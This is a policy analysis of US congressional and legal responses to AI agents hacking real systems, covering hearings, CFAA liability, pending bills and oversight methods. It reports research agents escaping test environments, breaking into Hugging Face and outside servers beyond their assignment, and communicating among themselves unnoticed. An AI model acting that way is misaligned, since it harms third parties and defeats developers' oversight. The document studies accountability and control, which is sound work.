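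On 13 October Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the White House instead of the companies. They addressed the letter to Michael Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also coordinates AI policy. According to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026), the senators cited reports that hundreds of incidents, and possibly tens of thousands, may have gone unnoticed at OpenAI for months, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody had a reliable count.

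Cantwell and Rounds wanted the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, to write measurable security standards. These would cover both the models and the places where companies test them, which is where the weakness that mattered in July was. They also wanted CAISI to hire more experts, national laboratories to become federal test sites, and universities and other independent groups to be able to run tests.

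The administration's testing program was still voluntary at the time, and its agreement with the companies was secret. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December a White House group called the SI Force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This partly meets what the senators wanted, though no source says their letter prompted it.

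### The December hearing and the main positions

Two House Oversight subcommittees held a joint hearing on 2 December, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) page. By then, few people involved denied that models could hack. The debate was over whether the government should cooperate with the companies, enforce existing laws, or write new ones.

Supporters of partnership argue that the companies know their models best and often see misuse first, so the government needs their information and early access to the models. At the June hearing, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls so that companies could share warnings without legal risk. If China is only four to six months behind, badly designed rules could also cause the United States to lose its lead. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing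 cyber incidents* that in December Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, suggested that private organizations might have to lead on safeguards.

The main weakness of this approach is that companies can share only what they know. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face had shut them out, so even a fully cooperative company would have told the government too late.

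Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws against fraud, theft and unauthorized access fell short before Congress wrote new ones. He also worried that the technology would change during the two or three years it might take to develop a regulation, a concern supported by the speed of progress since April.

Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) technologist now at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, made the best case for this view. He argued that people had designed the test environments, handed out the credentials, set the goals and started the runs. The law could require them to take reasonable care. The FTC can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, including poor data security. Chilson said the FTC could set a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks if regulators decided that current law gave developers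 too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm.

Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wanted rules requiring developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking skills before release, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators enough access to check their safeguards. ARI (2026) and other groups had made a similar case to the Senate in September, arguing that companies decide how much to disclose when disclosure is voluntary. The best argument for such rules is that investigators and prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, while a test before release might prevent it. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, added that a company that builds such models must also secure the systems it runs them on.

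Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that CISA had not fully implemented a 2022 law requiring critical infrastructure operators, including utilities, to report cyber incidents. Until it does, the government will have incomplete information about many attacks. The reports could also help supply the missing count of successful attacks if they recorded whether attackers had used AI.

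The hearing settled none of these issues. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January, after their gains in the midterm elections.

### Why hacking law fits AI agents poorly

Burlison named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal hacking law, as one that might already cover AI misuse. The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department guidance calls for prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

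If an engineer at an AI company guesses a water utility's password and logs in to its billing server, a prosecutor has a straightforward case, because the engineer knows whose server it is and that nobody gave permission. Suppose instead that the engineer tells an agent to break into a practice target in a test that was meant to be sealed, but someone has left the internet connection open and the agent logs in to the same utility's server. The utility suffers the same harm, but the engineer didn't choose it as a target and may not hear about it for months. A prosecutor can't charge the agent, even if it worked out that the server was real.

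Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, argued the opposing case before the Senate subcommittee in September. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession. The comparison shows how odd the gap is, especially since many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment. But it also changes the legal question, because a company can be criminally liable for what its employees knowingly do for it, and courts have not established that an AI agent's reasoning counts as its developer's knowledge.

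Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's computer crime cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over these incidents as the law stands. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that legal experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought criminal cases would face an extremely high burden. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that a person who knowingly did the same thing would be committing a crime.

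Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks repeated incidents change this. The first company whose agent escaped could say it didn't know this was possible, but after several incidents no company can. That is a good argument that the companies should have taken more care, but it is less convincing as proof of intent, because knowing that some test may go wrong is different from knowing that a particular agent is inside someone else's server. A court might accept it as proof of intent if a company kept running the same test after learning that agents were escaping from it.

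A recent ruling on AI shopping and browsing tools, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, doesn't resolve the problem either. The court held that when an AI agent helped a user navigate a website, the user was the one accessing it under the CFAA (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The ruling depended on the facts, and Ropes & Gray thought it could matter whether the user's device or the AI company's servers contacted the site. In a laboratory test, there is no outside user to hold responsible. Even if a court decided that OpenAI itself had accessed Hugging Face, a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

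Civil negligence fits better. The injured company would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and further incidents would make that harm easier to foresee, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible even though they didn't want anyone to get hurt. A small utility, though, would first have to discover the intrusion, and suing an AI company would then be slow and expensive.

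Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", but CyberScoop later mentioned only a suggestion by Hawley. Bailey doubted that such a change would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to apply to any technology. Congress would also have to decide what the operator must have known. Keeping the current standard would change little, but requiring no knowledge could expose a careful tester to criminal charges for an accident.

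### The main bills

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main content | Status by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Government can order a model shut down | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D), with Obernolte (R) on the original only | Independent evaluations, no binding federal safety standards | Revised version released |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, liability | Discussion draft |
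| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Government approval before release | Announced in the Senate |

The AI Kill Switch Act was an early response to the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow a dangerous model and report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to pass it in 2026 (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A shutdown order helps only after someone knows about a problem, so it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. It also can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

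Garbarino supported Obernolte's framework in June, and it became the FRONTIER Act. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) identifies the bill as H.R. 9925 and says it could become the first comprehensive national system for overseeing the most advanced AI. By December Trahan had published a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she said the two were still talking. Losing its Republican co-leader makes the bill harder to pass in a closely divided Congress.

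Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act outline on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require companies to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open, with civil penalties for violations. The government would get emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued that no industry should police itself. Maloy, a Utah Republican, emphasized clear rules, outside checks and states' freedom to add their own.

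A discussion draft of a bill followed the briefings within about two weeks. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would avoid the CFAA's intent problem.

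Most of the bill's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most provisions would start in July 2028. Models that could break into AISI's much harder Zero Energy network came less than eight months after Mythos Preview, so Burlison's worry about slow rules applies to this bill too.

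The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations for testing. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

In September Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate safety bill that people close to the talks called the only realistic chance before the elections. Hashim and colleagues didn't list the bill among the serious proposals in December. OpenAI was also lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements by September, so the companies no longer all preferred voluntary cooperation. A new bipartisan caucus formed in November to work on legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety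 legislation*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

### Closed briefings as a form of oversight

A closed briefing is the right place for some information, such as details of unpatched flaws or intelligence about Chinese distillation. If Anthropic found a zero-day in software that runs water pumps, it could tell cleared committee staff, who could then ask whether CISA was ready to help utilities install a fix.

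The company chooses what to show in a briefing. In the banking demonstration, for example, Garbarino saw the model succeed, but the public account gives no failure rate. Staff could have asked for one, but they could not easily have checked the answer without access to the model. Few offices have anyone who could test the model, and Garbarino thought most of his colleagues didn't understand the technology.

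Even an honest company may leave out something important because it doesn't know about it. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins during testing happened in April, but the company didn't discover it until July, so it couldn't have disclosed it at the May demonstration even if asked.

| Method | Who chooses the evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | Mostly the company | Staff, with limited means |
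| Sworn public testimony | The committee asks, the witness answers | Anyone, from the record |
| Document request | The committee, if the company complies | Staff, and the public if released |
| Independent testing | The tester, within the access it has | Other testers with similar access |

Sworn testimony puts a named person on the record, and knowingly lying under oath is a crime. But an oath doesn't make a witness better informed, and witnesses can't discuss unpatched flaws in open session. The June hearing was also less useful because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sent a witness to answer questions about its own model.

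Documents are better for finding out what a company knew and when. OpenAI's internal messages from May and June would show who noticed that its agents were communicating and what they did about it. Employees wrote those messages before they knew Congress would be interested, so the messages are less likely to be tailored to an audience. A company can refuse a request made by letter, so Congress may need a subpoena to get them. The select committee on AI that some House Democrats want could issue one, but Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may resist giving up part of their role.

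Independent tests are the best check on claims about what a model can do. AISI ran the same attack ten times and reported how often each model failed, which a single live demonstration can't show. But tests can't show whether managers ignored a warning, and testers need access. Painter told senators that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it, and nondisclosure agreements limit what its researchers can discuss. An evaluator that needs an invitation can check a company's claims but can't insist on examining things the company doesn't want examined.

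Committees could make closed briefings much more useful by combining these methods. After a demonstration like the one with the bank, staff could ask for the full logs and the number of failed attempts, then have a government tester repeat it on a system the company had never seen. Committees could also publish a short unclassified account of who attended, what the company claimed and which claims someone had checked. None of this would reveal how to exploit a particular flaw.
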